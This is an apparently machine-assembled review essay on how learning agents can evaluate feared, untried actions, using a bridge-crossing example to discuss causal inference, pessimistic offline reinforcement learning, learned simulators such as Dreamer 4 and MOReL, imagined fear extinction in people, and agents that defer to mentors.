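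Simple observation is misleading when causes affect one another, as they usually do. Suppose half of all seasons are rainy, and that rainy seasons are cool 80 per cent of the time and dry seasons 20 per cent of the time. In cool weather, the crop succeeds with probability 0.9 if the season is rainy and 0.4 if it is dry. Four out of five cool seasons are rainy, so the farmer sees the crop succeed in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80 per cent, of them. Shades do not affect rainfall, so if she put them up every season, half of those seasons would still be dry, and the crop would succeed in only 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 65 per cent, of them. She can work out this figure without shading any fields, provided she knows that rain affects temperature and has recorded both.

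Lattimore and colleagues point out that this calculation fails if dry seasons are never cool, because the farmer then has no record of how the crop does in cool, dry weather. More data on cool seasons would not help. The success rate under shades is then 0.45 plus half of an unknown probability, so it could be anywhere from 45 to 95 per cent. They also assume that the farmer knows which arrows are in the diagram. If a cause she has not recorded affects both temperature and the crop, her 65 per cent may be wrong, and she may not be able to tell from her records.

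Hidden causes also make it harder to predict the effect of a combination of actions from experiments on each action alone. Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf (2025) show this in *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* with two abstract models, which can be illustrated with a medical example. Half of all patients have a hidden condition. Doctors give a first drug to exactly these patients, and a second drug to some of them. Some patients then have a side effect. Under one hypothesis, the second drug causes the side effect in half of the people with the condition. Under the other, it does so only if they are also taking the first drug.

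Now researchers run an experiment in which everyone gets the second drug, while doctors prescribe the first as usual. Everyone with the condition is still taking both, so the two hypotheses predict the same results, as they do for every other experiment that controls just one of the drugs. But if everyone got the second drug and nobody got the first, a quarter of all patients would have the side effect under one hypothesis, and nobody would under the other. *Learning Joint Nonlinear Effects from Single-variable Interventions* (2020) had also shown that experiments on one variable at a time cannot determine joint effects without some restriction on how the causes work.

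Kekić and colleagues prove that one such restriction is enough. The outcome must be a sum of contributions, one for each action, though each contribution can be nonlinear and have its own hidden cause. In the doctor's case, this means assuming that c is 0. They note that the effects of many drug combinations are roughly additive when no specific mechanism makes the drugs interact. Their theorem also requires the same combinations of actions to occur in every dataset. The feared combination must therefore sometimes occur without anyone imposing it, so the result is of limited use for an action that has never occurred.

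A causal model can also be used to infer what would have happened in a particular case if a different action had been taken. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation*, present this as a way to avoid risky exploration in healthcare. Suppose a patient's score after treatment equals the score before it, plus the effect of the treatment, plus a personal factor. A patient who starts at 10, takes a treatment with an effect of 2 and ends at 13 must have a personal factor of 1. With a treatment whose effect is 5, the same patient would have reached 16. Lu and colleagues prove that this inference doesn't require a simple formula, as long as the personal factor is independent of both the treatment and the patient's earlier state, and a larger factor always pushes the outcome in the same direction.

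The patient in this example did not need to take the second treatment, but the calculation used its effect of 5, which has to be learned from someone who did take it. Lu and colleagues train a neural network on recorded treatments and then give it alternative ones. If no patient in the records had a treatment like the alternative, the network's prediction depends on how it extrapolates. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews recent theorems about predicting the effects of unseen interventions and notes that each holds "in specific structural regimes".

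### Pessimism by design

Offline reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to act from a fixed record of past decisions, without trials of its own. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that this approach suits areas such as medicine and education, where experiments affect real people and accurate simulators are hard to build. The main question is what the record has to contain, a requirement researchers call coverage.

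One basic method gives more weight to cases of actions the old policy rarely took, as Alon and colleagues do with observed losses. If the new policy makes five decisions in a row that the old one made only one time in ten each, the weights multiply to 100,000, so a few lucky or unlucky cases can dominate the estimate. If the old policy never took the action, there are no cases to reweight. Other methods that Jiang and Xie describe avoid multiplying the weights, but their guarantees still require the data to cover the situations and actions that the new policy would lead to.

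Full coverage requires data on every policy, including terrible ones. *A Tutorial* (2025) gives the example of self-driving cars, which learn from records of human driving. Those records are almost entirely of ordinary driving. Researchers therefore looked for methods that need data on only one good policy.

Actions with little data can look good by chance. Suppose a record contains 100 cases of an action whose true value is 1, and one case each of 100 other actions whose true value is 0. If the noise in each case has a standard deviation of 1, the average for the good action will be 1, give or take 0.1, while the highest of the other 100 results will be about 2.5. An agent that picks the action with the highest average will almost certainly pick a worthless one.

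Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, solve this problem by subtracting from each estimate a penalty large enough to cover the likely error. With a penalty of three standard errors, the good action scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the luckiest of the others scores about 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so the agent chooses the good action. Learners that can run their own trials often add the same quantity as a bonus instead, which makes them more likely to try actions they know little about.

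The penalty keeps the agent away from actions it has no data on, even excellent ones. If the river rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent whose record contains only wading would give the bridge a pessimistic value of 0, the lowest possible, and would behave exactly as if it were sure the bridge would collapse. If its designers later retrain it on its own experience, the new record will also contain only wading, and the penalty on the bridge will be as large as before.

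Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's loss compared with the best policy is at most twice the total penalty along the path the best policy would take. This is a strong guarantee if the record covers that path well. But if the best policy uses the bridge and the record contains no crossings, the agent could wade for ever and still satisfy the guarantee. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can do much better with the same data, since a record of wading is equally consistent with a sound bridge and a rotten one.

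Whether an action counts as covered depends on the model. When Jin and colleagues assume that values are linear in known features, the penalty depends on how much data there is on each feature, so an untried action can have a small penalty. Suppose the doctor has given each drug alone to 99 patients. In the model without an interaction, the penalty for the combination is a constant times √(1/100 + 1/100), which is a constant times 0.14. If the model includes the interaction as a third feature, on which she has no data, the square root becomes √(1/100 + 1/100 + 1), or 1.01, and more patients on single drugs would never bring it below 1. With the same records, the doctor may therefore consider the combination well covered or not covered at all, depending on whether her model allows the drugs to interact.

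Surveys from 2025 and 2026 still present pessimism as a standard principle of offline learning. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that pessimism removes the need for uniform coverage, since the data have to cover only what the target policy can reach. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the resulting policy avoids poorly covered regions "even if the true value in those regions might be high". That caution is reasonable for a medical program that must not experiment on patients, but the standard offline method therefore preserves false pessimism about any action that neither the data nor the model's assumptions cover.

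### Why people manage

People rarely explore deadly options at random, yet they learn that many frightening things are safe. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has suggested several reasons, including that the universe is regular, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses will usually extrapolate well from what it has seen. Someone who has walked over many bridges doesn't need a separate theory for the next one. Kosoy adds that this can't be the whole explanation, because people do sometimes have to experiment.

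People also inherit knowledge. Parents tell their children that hot stoves burn, and adults can draw on what other people have found out, which helps keep their own experiments fairly safe. An adviser could do the same for an artificial agent. Evolution has probably supplied some knowledge as well, such as the expectation that the world has three dimensions and contains solid objects that push one another.

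Kosoy concedes that the same problem arises for whoever made the original discoveries. Humanity, treated as a single agent, did explore, and some of its members died doing so. It survived because, for most of history, one person could hardly do irreparable damage to everyone. Similarly, life has survived the evolution of new species because it is hard to produce one that wipes out all life. So the explanation depends partly on individual mistakes being unlikely to destroy everything, which an agent with access to a world-destroying button can't assume.

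The appeal to simplicity has its own problem because simplicity can be measured in more than one way. A common measure is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a hypothesis's predictions, but this length depends on the programming language. "The bridge is sound" may be shorter than "the bridge is sound until I change my habits" in one language, while the second may be a single built-in command in another. The choice of language matters less as data accumulate for predictions that the agent can check, but an action that the agent never takes produces no data to correct a bad choice. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior depends on this freedom to choose the language.

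SafeOpt depends on a similar choice, since someone has to decide how to measure the distance between two actions. Walking across a bridge with a heavy pack is close to walking across it without one if distance is measured by route, but far from it if distance is measured by load.

### The action as a free input

Forced trials were also supposed to prevent spurious counterfactuals. The methods in this section avoid them in another way, if the agent uses its model properly. The model is a function from actions to predicted outcomes, and the agent enters each available action in turn, whether or not it expects to take it. In a causal diagram, setting an action by intervention deletes every arrow that leads into it, so the calculation leaves out the agent's reasons for acting.

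Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem stopped searching for proofs and instead used a function that maps each bill to its face value. The function returns 10 for the ten, even if the agent is certain it will take the five. Similarly, an agent that is certain it will wade still gets a definite value for crossing, whereas conditional probability would give 0/0. The agent's low estimate of an action can no longer be true just because the agent avoids that action.

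Deleting the arrows can be a mistake if something in the world responds to how the agent makes decisions, as the interviewer who reads an applicant's source code does. A model that treats stealing as a free input leaves out that response, so it may predict that a habitual thief would get the job and keep what it steals.

An ordinary false belief can also persist inside the function. Suppose the stimulator has only whole-number settings, and the agent believes that value can change by up to 10 per unit when the true limit is 2. Setting 10 is worth at least 4.5, but the agent would need it to be worth at least 10 to certify setting 11. It therefore never leaves setting 10 and never observes how gradually the value changes. This is ordinary false pessimism, because avoiding setting 11 does not make the curve steep, and someone who knew the true limit could correct the agent.

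The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the true limit is 5 and the agent uses 2, it will certify setting 12 as worth at least 0.5 when the real value could be as low as −5.5. The doctor takes the same kind of risk if she assumes that her drugs do not interact (c = 0). Her records fit c = −20 equally well, so she will not find out whether she is right until a patient takes both drugs.

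## Trying the action in a simulation

An agent that fears crossing the bridge could write a program that models the river, the timber and the agent's weight, and then simulate the crossing. A collapse in the simulation would hurt no one. But the computer calculates the result from the program and the numbers the agent entered, whereas footprints and cart tracks come from the bridge itself.

An ideal reasoner, one that already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, would know what the program would print before running it. The printout would have a probability of 1 whether the real bridge is sound or rotten, so its likelihood ratio would be 1, and the agent's odds on "sound" would stay at 1 to 9.

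Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson (2011), in *The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals*, prove a version of this claim. Their agent sees a series of cases, each with some features and an outcome, and tries to predict the next outcome using hypotheses such as "objects put in the fire burn". Each hypothesis is defined as the set of all possible histories of the world that fit it. The agent gives every hypothesis a weight at the start and drops those that its observations refute. It considers one outcome more likely than another if the remaining hypotheses that predict it have more total weight.

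The same agent can answer questions about things that did not happen by using hypotheses that fit what did happen and also make a prediction about the alternative. It can conclude that someone's hand would have burned if she had put it in the fire, because practically all such hypotheses predict this. The hypotheses disagree about whether the US government would have averted the crisis by rescuing the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008. The agent has no idea what would happen if gravity did not exist, because it has never tested a hypothesis on anything similar.

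Suppose the agent is certain of one of these answers and records it as if it had observed the event. The new entry can change the agent's predictions only by eliminating a hypothesis. But the agent would not be certain of the answer if any hypothesis with positive weight contradicted it, so the entry eliminates nothing and the predictions stay the same. For example, if the agent at the river were sure that the bridge would have collapsed yesterday, recording that as an actual collapse would not change its predictions about today. Di Tillio and colleagues expect a similar result, under reasonable assumptions, for answers that are only probable.

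### What a limited reasoner can gain

No real agent can think of every hypothesis in advance and see everything that follows from each one. Di Tillio and colleagues suggest this is one reason people imagine alternatives. A reasoner may notice a possible rule only after spelling out a particular case. It may also find that its hypotheses have implications it does not accept, and change how much weight it gives them.

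Often the agent has simply not done the arithmetic. Suppose it has measured the weakest plank, which rests on a support at each end and is 4 metres long, 0.2 metres wide and 0.05 metres thick. It knows that it weighs 800 newtons and that oak of this quality withstands a stress of 40 million pascals. When it stands in the middle of the plank, the greatest stress is

1.5 × load × length / (width × thickness²)

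which comes to 9.6 million pascals, if we ignore the weight of the plank itself. The plank is about four times as strong as it needs to be. The agent had all these numbers while it was wading, but its estimate of 0.1 did not take account of what they implied.

If the calculation is too long for the agent to do in its head, the agent can treat the program's output as data. If it thinks the program is 19 times as likely to print "holds" for a sound bridge as for a rotten one, then "holds" is as informative as the cart tracks were, and is enough to make the agent cross. The agent learns nothing from running the same program again on the same numbers, since it already knows what the program will print.

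Di Tillio and colleagues also discuss statisticians who use a second model to fill gaps in their data. This can improve predictions when data are scarce, but only because the second model adds assumptions the first lacked. Di Tillio and colleagues suspect that people sometimes answer political what-if questions to suit the opinions they already hold. A frightened agent that writes its own simulation could go wrong in the same way.

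### Two simulators of the same bridge

The formula for the plank does not depend on the agent's habits. Engineers have checked it against many real beams, some of which they loaded to breaking point. In effect, other people have already run the feared trial, on other timber with nobody standing on it. The agent still needs the transfer assumption that this bridge behaves as those beams did and has no hidden rot. But it can test for rot by drilling into the planks from the bank.

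Suppose the agent instead trains a simulator on its own diary, which records a thousand days of wading. The simulator may predict wading very well, but the diary has no entries about crossing, so its predictions for crossing depend on the agent's starting beliefs or on how it happens to extrapolate. If the simulator keeps the agent's estimate of 0.1 for the probability that the bridge holds, the bridge will hold in about 1,000 of 10,000 simulated crossings and collapse in the rest. The average value will be about −8, the same as the agent's starting estimate.

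If the agent counts these simulated runs as real experience, its estimate becomes harder to correct. If its estimate of 0.1 works like a memory of one success in ten crossings, nine real successes would have corrected it before the simulation. Afterwards, its memory contains 1,001 successes in 10,010 crossings, and correcting the estimate takes 8,009 real successes. With one forced crossing every hundred days, that would take about 2,200 years instead of two and a half.

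### Practising in a recorded world

Simulators that learn from other people's actions fall between these two cases. The most ambitious example is Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play the video game Minecraft without playing it (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). It learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of hired players, which included every keystroke and mouse movement. A neural network first learned to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. The researchers then trained it to imitate the players and to predict rewards. Finally, the agent practised inside the network's predictions. Starting from moments in the recordings, it chose actions, the network generated what would follow, and the training made actions more likely if they led to higher predicted rewards.

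Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in the real game for 1,000 hour-long episodes, each starting in a new random world with no equipment. The goal was to find a diamond, which takes experienced human players about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions because they first have to make a series of better tools. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and got a diamond in 0.7 per cent. An agent that started from a large pretrained vision-language model and imitated the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent.

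The researchers also tested a version of Dreamer 4 that had the same world model but had only imitated the players, without practising. It did worse, especially on the later tools. Both versions had learned from the same recordings, so practice gave the full agent no new information about Minecraft. The full agent improved by working out more of what the recordings implied, as one would expect of a limited reasoner.

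A simulator is useful for correcting false pessimism only if it responds correctly to actions that are unusual in the data. To check this, a person tried 16 tasks in several simulated versions of Minecraft, and succeeded at 14 in Dreamer 4's simulator and 5 in the best of the others. In that other simulator, large structures appeared by themselves after the person had placed a few blocks. It seems to have learned what players usually build next, and to have shown that regardless of what this player did. A simulator with the same fault could show an agent wading even after the agent chose to cross.

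Hafner and colleagues tested transfer more directly by withholding all records of actions from two of the game's three regions, so that the network had only video of them. Its predictions in those regions scored 76 on one measure of image accuracy and 80 on another, on a scale where 0 is the performance of a network trained without any action records and 100 is that of one trained with all of them. The network had learned from the first region what the controls do and applied this to the others. But when the researchers left out all video of one of these regions, the network generated poor images of it.

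Dreamer 4 is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn from a simulator to do things it has never done, but weaker evidence about things that nobody has done. The recordings it learned from presumably include the hired players falling off cliffs and drowning. The training also penalises the agent for moving too far from the players' recorded behaviour, to keep it within what Hafner and colleagues call "the space of reasonable behaviors". The simulation is still far from a copy of the game. Its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change into other objects.

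### Replaying a recorded day

In an older method, the agent starts from a real, recorded situation instead of an invented one and simulates what a different choice would have led to. Lu and colleagues' inference about individual patients does this for a single treatment. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, applied the idea to long sequences of actions and called the algorithm counterfactually-guided policy search.

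The method has three steps. First, the agent uses the record to infer everything about the situation that it could not influence, which Buesing and colleagues call the scenario. Second, it replaces the policy that produced the record with the one it wants to evaluate. Third, it runs the model on the same scenario. At the river, the agent might work out from yesterday's log how strong the wind was and how high the water was, and then simulate crossing the bridge in those conditions.

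Buesing and colleagues tried this on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes three boxes onto three targets in a ten-by-ten grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. To make it harder, they blanked out each square with probability 0.9 at every step, so the player had to piece the layout together over time. They used records from a policy that moved at random to predict the performance of three other policies, which ranged from almost perfect to almost random.

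The model's predictions were badly wrong when it had to invent puzzles from scratch, many of which could not be solved, but accurate when it inferred each puzzle from a full record of 50 steps. Reweighting the recorded moves, the basic method of offline learning, failed with relative errors above 80 per cent because the moves were random and too unlike those of the policies under test. In a second experiment, agents trained on inferred puzzles did better than agents trained on invented ones.

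But the records supplied only the layout of each puzzle. Buesing and colleagues gave the model the true rules for what happens when the player pushes a box, and let it see the hidden layouts while it was learning to infer them. An agent at the river that has only its diary can work out what yesterday's wind was this way, but not how the bridge responds to a load. Buesing and colleagues add that mistakes about the scenario can make untried actions look too good. An agent that blames its own action for a bad result that circumstances caused will expect too much of the alternatives.

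### Two ways for a simulator to be wrong

Suppose a simulator has learned from walks across meadows that level surfaces support a walker, and it treats the river's surface the same way. An agent that uses this simulator to plan the quickest route will try to walk straight across the deepest pool. Planning makes such errors matter more, because a search for the action with the best simulated result tends to pick one whose result the simulator overestimates. Researchers call this model exploitation.

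The choice of training data can also create false optimism. Half of the clips that Hafner and colleagues used for training showed players completing a task. They used these clips to teach the agent how to act, but not to teach the network how the world responds, because the network might then have overestimated how often digging turns up diamonds.

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) measured the damage from exploitation in simulated robots that had to learn to move. An agent that trusted its learned model did fairly well at first. But on three of the four robots, its real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of planning, even though each round was supposed to improve the policy.

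Their own method, MOReL, prevents this by making the model pessimistic. MOReL learns a model from the records and marks every combination of situation and action as known or unknown. In theory, a combination is known only if the agent can guarantee that the model's predictions for it are nearly right. In practice, MOReL trains four networks on the same records and marks a combination as unknown if their predictions differ by more than a set amount. Any unknown combination takes the simulated agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a large penalty at every step. The agent then plans in this altered model.

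The 20 tests paired each of the four robots with five sets of records. MOReL got the best results in 12 of them, and the next best method did so in 5. MOReL's performance also kept improving as planning went on.

For the agent at the river, though, the remedy reproduces the fear in the simulator. The diary contains no crossings, so MOReL marks crossing as unknown, and a simulated agent that steps onto the bridge gets −10 every day from then on. This is almost the same as the punishing environment in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, except that MOReL's penalty would disappear if someone else supplied records of crossings. Kidambi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mark an action as unknown even when the model's prediction for it is accurate, because it treats an action as known only if the agent can guarantee that accuracy.

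Their guarantee about the final policy shows how much this can cost. Suppose that rewards lie between −10 and +10 and that each day counts 0.95 times as much as the day before. Apart from smaller terms for errors in the learned model and in planning, the agent's total can fall short of the best possible by up to

400 × 0.95^T

where T is the number of days before the best policy first does something unknown. If the best policy crosses the bridge on the first day, T is 0 and the shortfall can be as large as 400. That is the whole distance between the worst possible total, −200, and the best, +200, so the guarantee is empty. If the best policy doesn't need the bridge for 100 days, the limit is about 2.4. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that uses only the records can do much better, as Jin and colleagues found for offline learning with penalties.

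Researchers still use the construction. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls MOReL the "canonical method" for penalising a learned model's predictions about actions outside the data. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a milder version, in which the simulated run ends when the agent takes an unknown action, and the agent earns no further reward. The agent would still avoid the bridge if wading had any positive value.

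The agent will discover its simulator's mistake about the deep pool when it steps in, if it survives, but it will never discover a mistake about the bridge. A designer who fears disasters still has good reason to prefer the mistake about the bridge, and can reduce the loss from it by giving the simulator independent knowledge. Kidambi and colleagues note that a physics-based model may support guarantees further from the data, so fewer actions would lead to HALT.

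### Imagining a feared sound

People can rehearse frightening situations in their heads, and therapists use this to treat anxiety. Reddan, Wager and Schiller (2018), in *Attenuating Neural Threat Expression with Imagination*, tested this method on a fear they had created themselves. According to Neuroscience News' *Imagination Really Can Set You Free From Fear*, 68 people heard two tones, one of which came with electric shocks. The shock followed this tone about a third of the time, according to an account on Thrive Global.

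The researchers then divided the participants at random into three groups. The first heard the tones again without any shocks. This procedure, called extinction, is the usual way to weaken a learned fear. The second group only imagined hearing the tones, and the third imagined birdsong and rain. Afterwards, everyone heard the real tones again while the researchers measured their brain activity and bodily reactions.

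Reddan and colleagues found that imagining the tones reduced both kinds of response as effectively as hearing them. The University of Colorado Boulder reports that the fear persisted in the third group, so imagining something pleasant was not enough. According to Mount Sinai, where one of the researchers worked, imagined extinction worked better in people whose auditory cortex, which processes sound, was more active during the exercise.

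The experiment averaged about 23 people per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between real and imagined extinction. A later study of 28 people, *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex activity during extinction recall suggests successful extinction learning*, also found signs in the brain that imagined extinction had worked, but cautions that the effect may be weaker than that of real exposure. *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction* (2025) found the effect even in people who cannot form mental pictures, but fear returned in every group when the researchers tried to reinstate it later the same day.

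These experiments measured fear responses, not beliefs about what will happen. Participants' fear diminished even though imagining a tone without a shock is no evidence that the real tone is safe. They could have imagined it just as easily if the researchers had planned to continue the shocks. Imagined practice may help someone who has good reason to think that a bridge is sound but can't bring herself to step onto it. However, it could weaken a useful response if the fear is justified.

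### Making the simulated agent cross

A simulation of the bridge may also have to include the agent, since the agent's weight, gait and decisions can affect the result. But an exact copy of the agent has the same fear, so it will wade in every run instead of crossing the bridge. If the copy also runs a simulation before it decides, that simulation must include another copy, and so on without end.

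Waiting for runs in which the copy happens to cross would get round this, but it could make a sound bridge look dangerous. Suppose the simulated bridge is sound, and a rare fault in the copy's circuits makes it cross once in 10,000 runs. Nine out of ten faulty copies also stumble over the edge, which has a value of −10, while a safe crossing has a value of +10. The average value of the runs with a crossing is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8. This conditional expectation is low because the copy crosses only when it is faulty, as in Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic ray example. If the programmer instead makes a healthy copy cross, every run has a value of +10, which is the counterfactual expectation the agent needs.

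The designers therefore have to make the simulated agent take the action. Buesing and colleagues do this when they replace one policy with another, and Dreamer 4 does it to a lesser degree, because it picks its actions partly at random while it practises. This is forced exploration inside a simulation. The agent can press a button that destroys the simulated world as often as its designers like, and doing so only takes some computing time.

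Like any forced trial, a simulation shows what happens when something other than the agent's own judgment makes it act. The real world may respond differently to a deliberate choice, as the interviewer who can read an applicant's source code does. Even in an ordinary game, a player has to predict how her opponents would react to a move that neither she nor they expect her to make.

Di Tillio and colleagues consider a player whose hypotheses are that everyone plays correctly on the last move, on the last two moves, on the last three, and so on. If she imagines making a wrong move five moves before the end, she has to drop the hypotheses about the last five moves or more. She keeps those about the last four or fewer, so she predicts correct play from then on and sees that the wrong move would gain her nothing. Di Tillio and colleagues note that other starting weights might lead to a different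 prediction. For instance, her opponents might take one strange move as a sign that more would follow.

The ferryman at the river poses a similar problem. He might ignore a single crossing but loosen the planks once a regular customer stopped paying him. The agent could discover this in a simulation only by giving its copy a lasting habit of using the bridge. Even then, the simulated planks would come loose only if the programmer already knew what the ferryman was like.

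## Watching or asking someone who takes the action

Unlike a simulated crossing, another agent's crossing tests the real bridge, and the learner takes no risk. But the learner must also believe that the bridge would hold for it too. The hundred strangers who crossed safely persuaded the trusting agent but not the suspicious one, which feared that the bridge would collapse only for it.

A mentor can narrow this gap by controlling the learner's own body. A mentor is another agent, human or machine, that can act in the learner's place or advise it. If a human driver takes over a self-driving car on an icy hill, the drive still shows how the car's own tyres and brakes handle the ice. A mentor who steered the learner's body across the bridge would likewise show how the bridge behaves under the learner's weight.

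In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the problem facing an agent without help "Heaven or Hell". One untried action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that considers many models of the world and many models of its mentor. It gives each one a positive weight and updates the weights by Bayes' theorem. The true world and the mentor's true policy must be among the models. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so do the values of policies. At every step, the agent does the following:

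1. It ranks its world models by probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a fixed number β, such as 0.95.
2. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any of these models predicts. It picks the policy for which this worst-case value is highest.
3. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what acting like that mentor would be worth in that world.
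4. It adds a random positive number to the worst-case value from step 2. If the mentor's value from step 3 is greater than this sum, or if the worst-case value is 0, the mentor chooses the next action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

Suppose a safe crossing gives a reward of 1, wading gives 0.5, and a collapse gives 0 forever. The agent assigns the "sound" model a probability of 0.1 and the "rotten" model 0.9, and β is 0.95. Neither probability exceeds β, so the agent considers both models. The worst-case value is 0 for crossing and 0.5 for wading, so the agent's own policy is to wade.

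The agent also thinks the mentor is equally likely to be one who always crosses or one who always wades. In step 3, it draws a sound bridge and a crossing mentor with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and acting like the mentor is then worth 1. If the random number in step 4 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, it is below 0.5 a quarter of the time. The agent therefore defers with probability 0.0125, or about once in 80 days. If the mentor then crosses safely, the agent drops the "rotten" hypothesis and crosses by its own choice from then on.

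The agent learns as much from this crossing as it would if it had made the decision to cross. Its world models take in a history of actions, observations and rewards, which doesn't record who chose each action. So no model can directly represent a bridge that holds when the mentor decides to cross and collapses when the agent does. The agent makes the transfer assumption by leaving this information out of the history. The mentor's decision to cross changes only the agent's opinion of the mentor, and the agent learns about the bridge only when it sees the result.

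One crossing was enough because there were only two world models. A richer set would include a model in which the bridge survives one crossing and fails at the second, and the agent might have to watch many crossings before it excluded that model from its worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. They do not say how long this takes. No one could run the agent with a rich set of models, because the calculations would be too large.

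The random draw in step 3 also helps with a dogmatic prior. If Leike and Hutter's punishing environment had a weight of 0.99 and a sound bridge had the remaining 0.01, the agent in the example would still defer about once in 800 days. If the mentor then crossed safely, the agent could rule out the punishing environment.

Cohen and Hutter use a similar threat to make the agent safe. For any event that has never happened, such as someone crossing the bridge, the agent has a model that matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever, like the punishing twins in Leike's thesis. If β is high enough, this model stays among those the agent considers, so the worst-case value of causing the event is 0. The agent therefore does something else or defers.

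The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the initial weight of the true model and c is the twin's initial weight divided by w. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, a β of 0.9999 gives a probability of at least 0.9, but a β of 0.999 gives no guarantee at all. The designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it. It only has to be simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

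This protection covers harmless events as well as disasters, so a very pessimistic agent leaves it to its mentor to cause any kind of event for the first time. If the mentor is also afraid of the bridge, the mentor will wade when the agent defers. The agent in the example then concludes that the mentor always wades, never defers again, and keeps wading forever. This satisfies the guarantee because the agent does as well as its mentor.

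A mentor who is merely inconsistent does less harm. In another example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, so it can surpass its mentor by choosing well among the actions the mentor takes.

### Inferring safety from an adviser's choices

The agent in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) also learns from its adviser's choices. It considers a finite number N of hypotheses, each describing a world with finitely many states and how the adviser behaves in it. Under every hypothesis and in every state, the adviser must never do anything that permanently lowers the rewards the agent can get, and must take a long-run optimal action with probability above some minimum ε.

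The agent regularly draws a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and plans the best actions for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action in the current state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because the adviser never does anything ruinous. If not, the agent lets the adviser choose. The agent permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

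An agent of this kind can become sure that the bridge is safe before anyone has reached the far side. Suppose it thinks the bridge is equally likely to be sound or rotten, and that a collapse would be permanent. The adviser crosses a tenth of the time if the bridge is sound and never crosses if it is rotten, so the agent can rule out a rotten bridge as soon as the adviser sets out. This takes ten delegations on average.

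Each delegation removes some of the agent's uncertainty, so the agent needs only a limited number of them. In a slightly simplified version of the problem, Kosoy bounds the expected number by ln N/(ηε), up to a constant factor, where N is the number of hypotheses. With N = 10, η = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 460.

The final bounds depend on the agent's horizon H, roughly the number of future steps it cares about. The agent's total regret compared with the best policy grows no faster than H^(3/4), and the number of times it delegates grows like H^(1/4). For a horizon of 10,000 steps, these are 1,000 and 10, before multiplying by constants that grow quickly with N. Regret per step therefore shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, even if the adviser rarely takes the best action.

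A fearful adviser breaks the second condition, and none of the agent's hypotheses allow for this. Suppose the bridge is sound but the adviser always wades. Each delegation then multiplies the agent's odds that the bridge is sound by 0.9. After 28 delegations, the probability of "sound" is below 0.05, and the agent permanently discards that hypothesis. Because Kosoy's agent treats the adviser's fear as evidence about the timber, it can go from not knowing whether the bridge is sound to falsely believing that it isn't.

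### Learning only what to do

An agent may see no useful results at all. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a new situation in each of T rounds and must either act or ask its mentor. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these chances across rounds. It never observes the chances and learns only which action the mentor takes when asked.

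The agent therefore needs a way to apply the mentor's answer in one situation to others. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization". If the agent copies the mentor's action from one situation in another, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what it would be with the mentor's action for the new situation by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. This resembles the bound in SafeOpt, but it compares situations instead of actions, and the agent doesn't have to know L.

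This assumption is not enough on its own. Suppose situations are points on a line divided into 10,000 equal sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one. The agent can't use the safe action in one section to work out which action is safe in the next. If L is 1 and the line has length 1, the risky action causes catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds must guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half its guesses are wrong. Its chance of surviving all million rounds is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive. Plaut and colleagues prove in general that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the largest possible.

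They avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy comes from a known class of policies with limited complexity. Their algorithm occasionally asks the mentor at random to learn which policy fits best. It also asks before taking an action if it has never seen the mentor take that action in a situation close enough to the current one. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the distance check keeps each mistake small.

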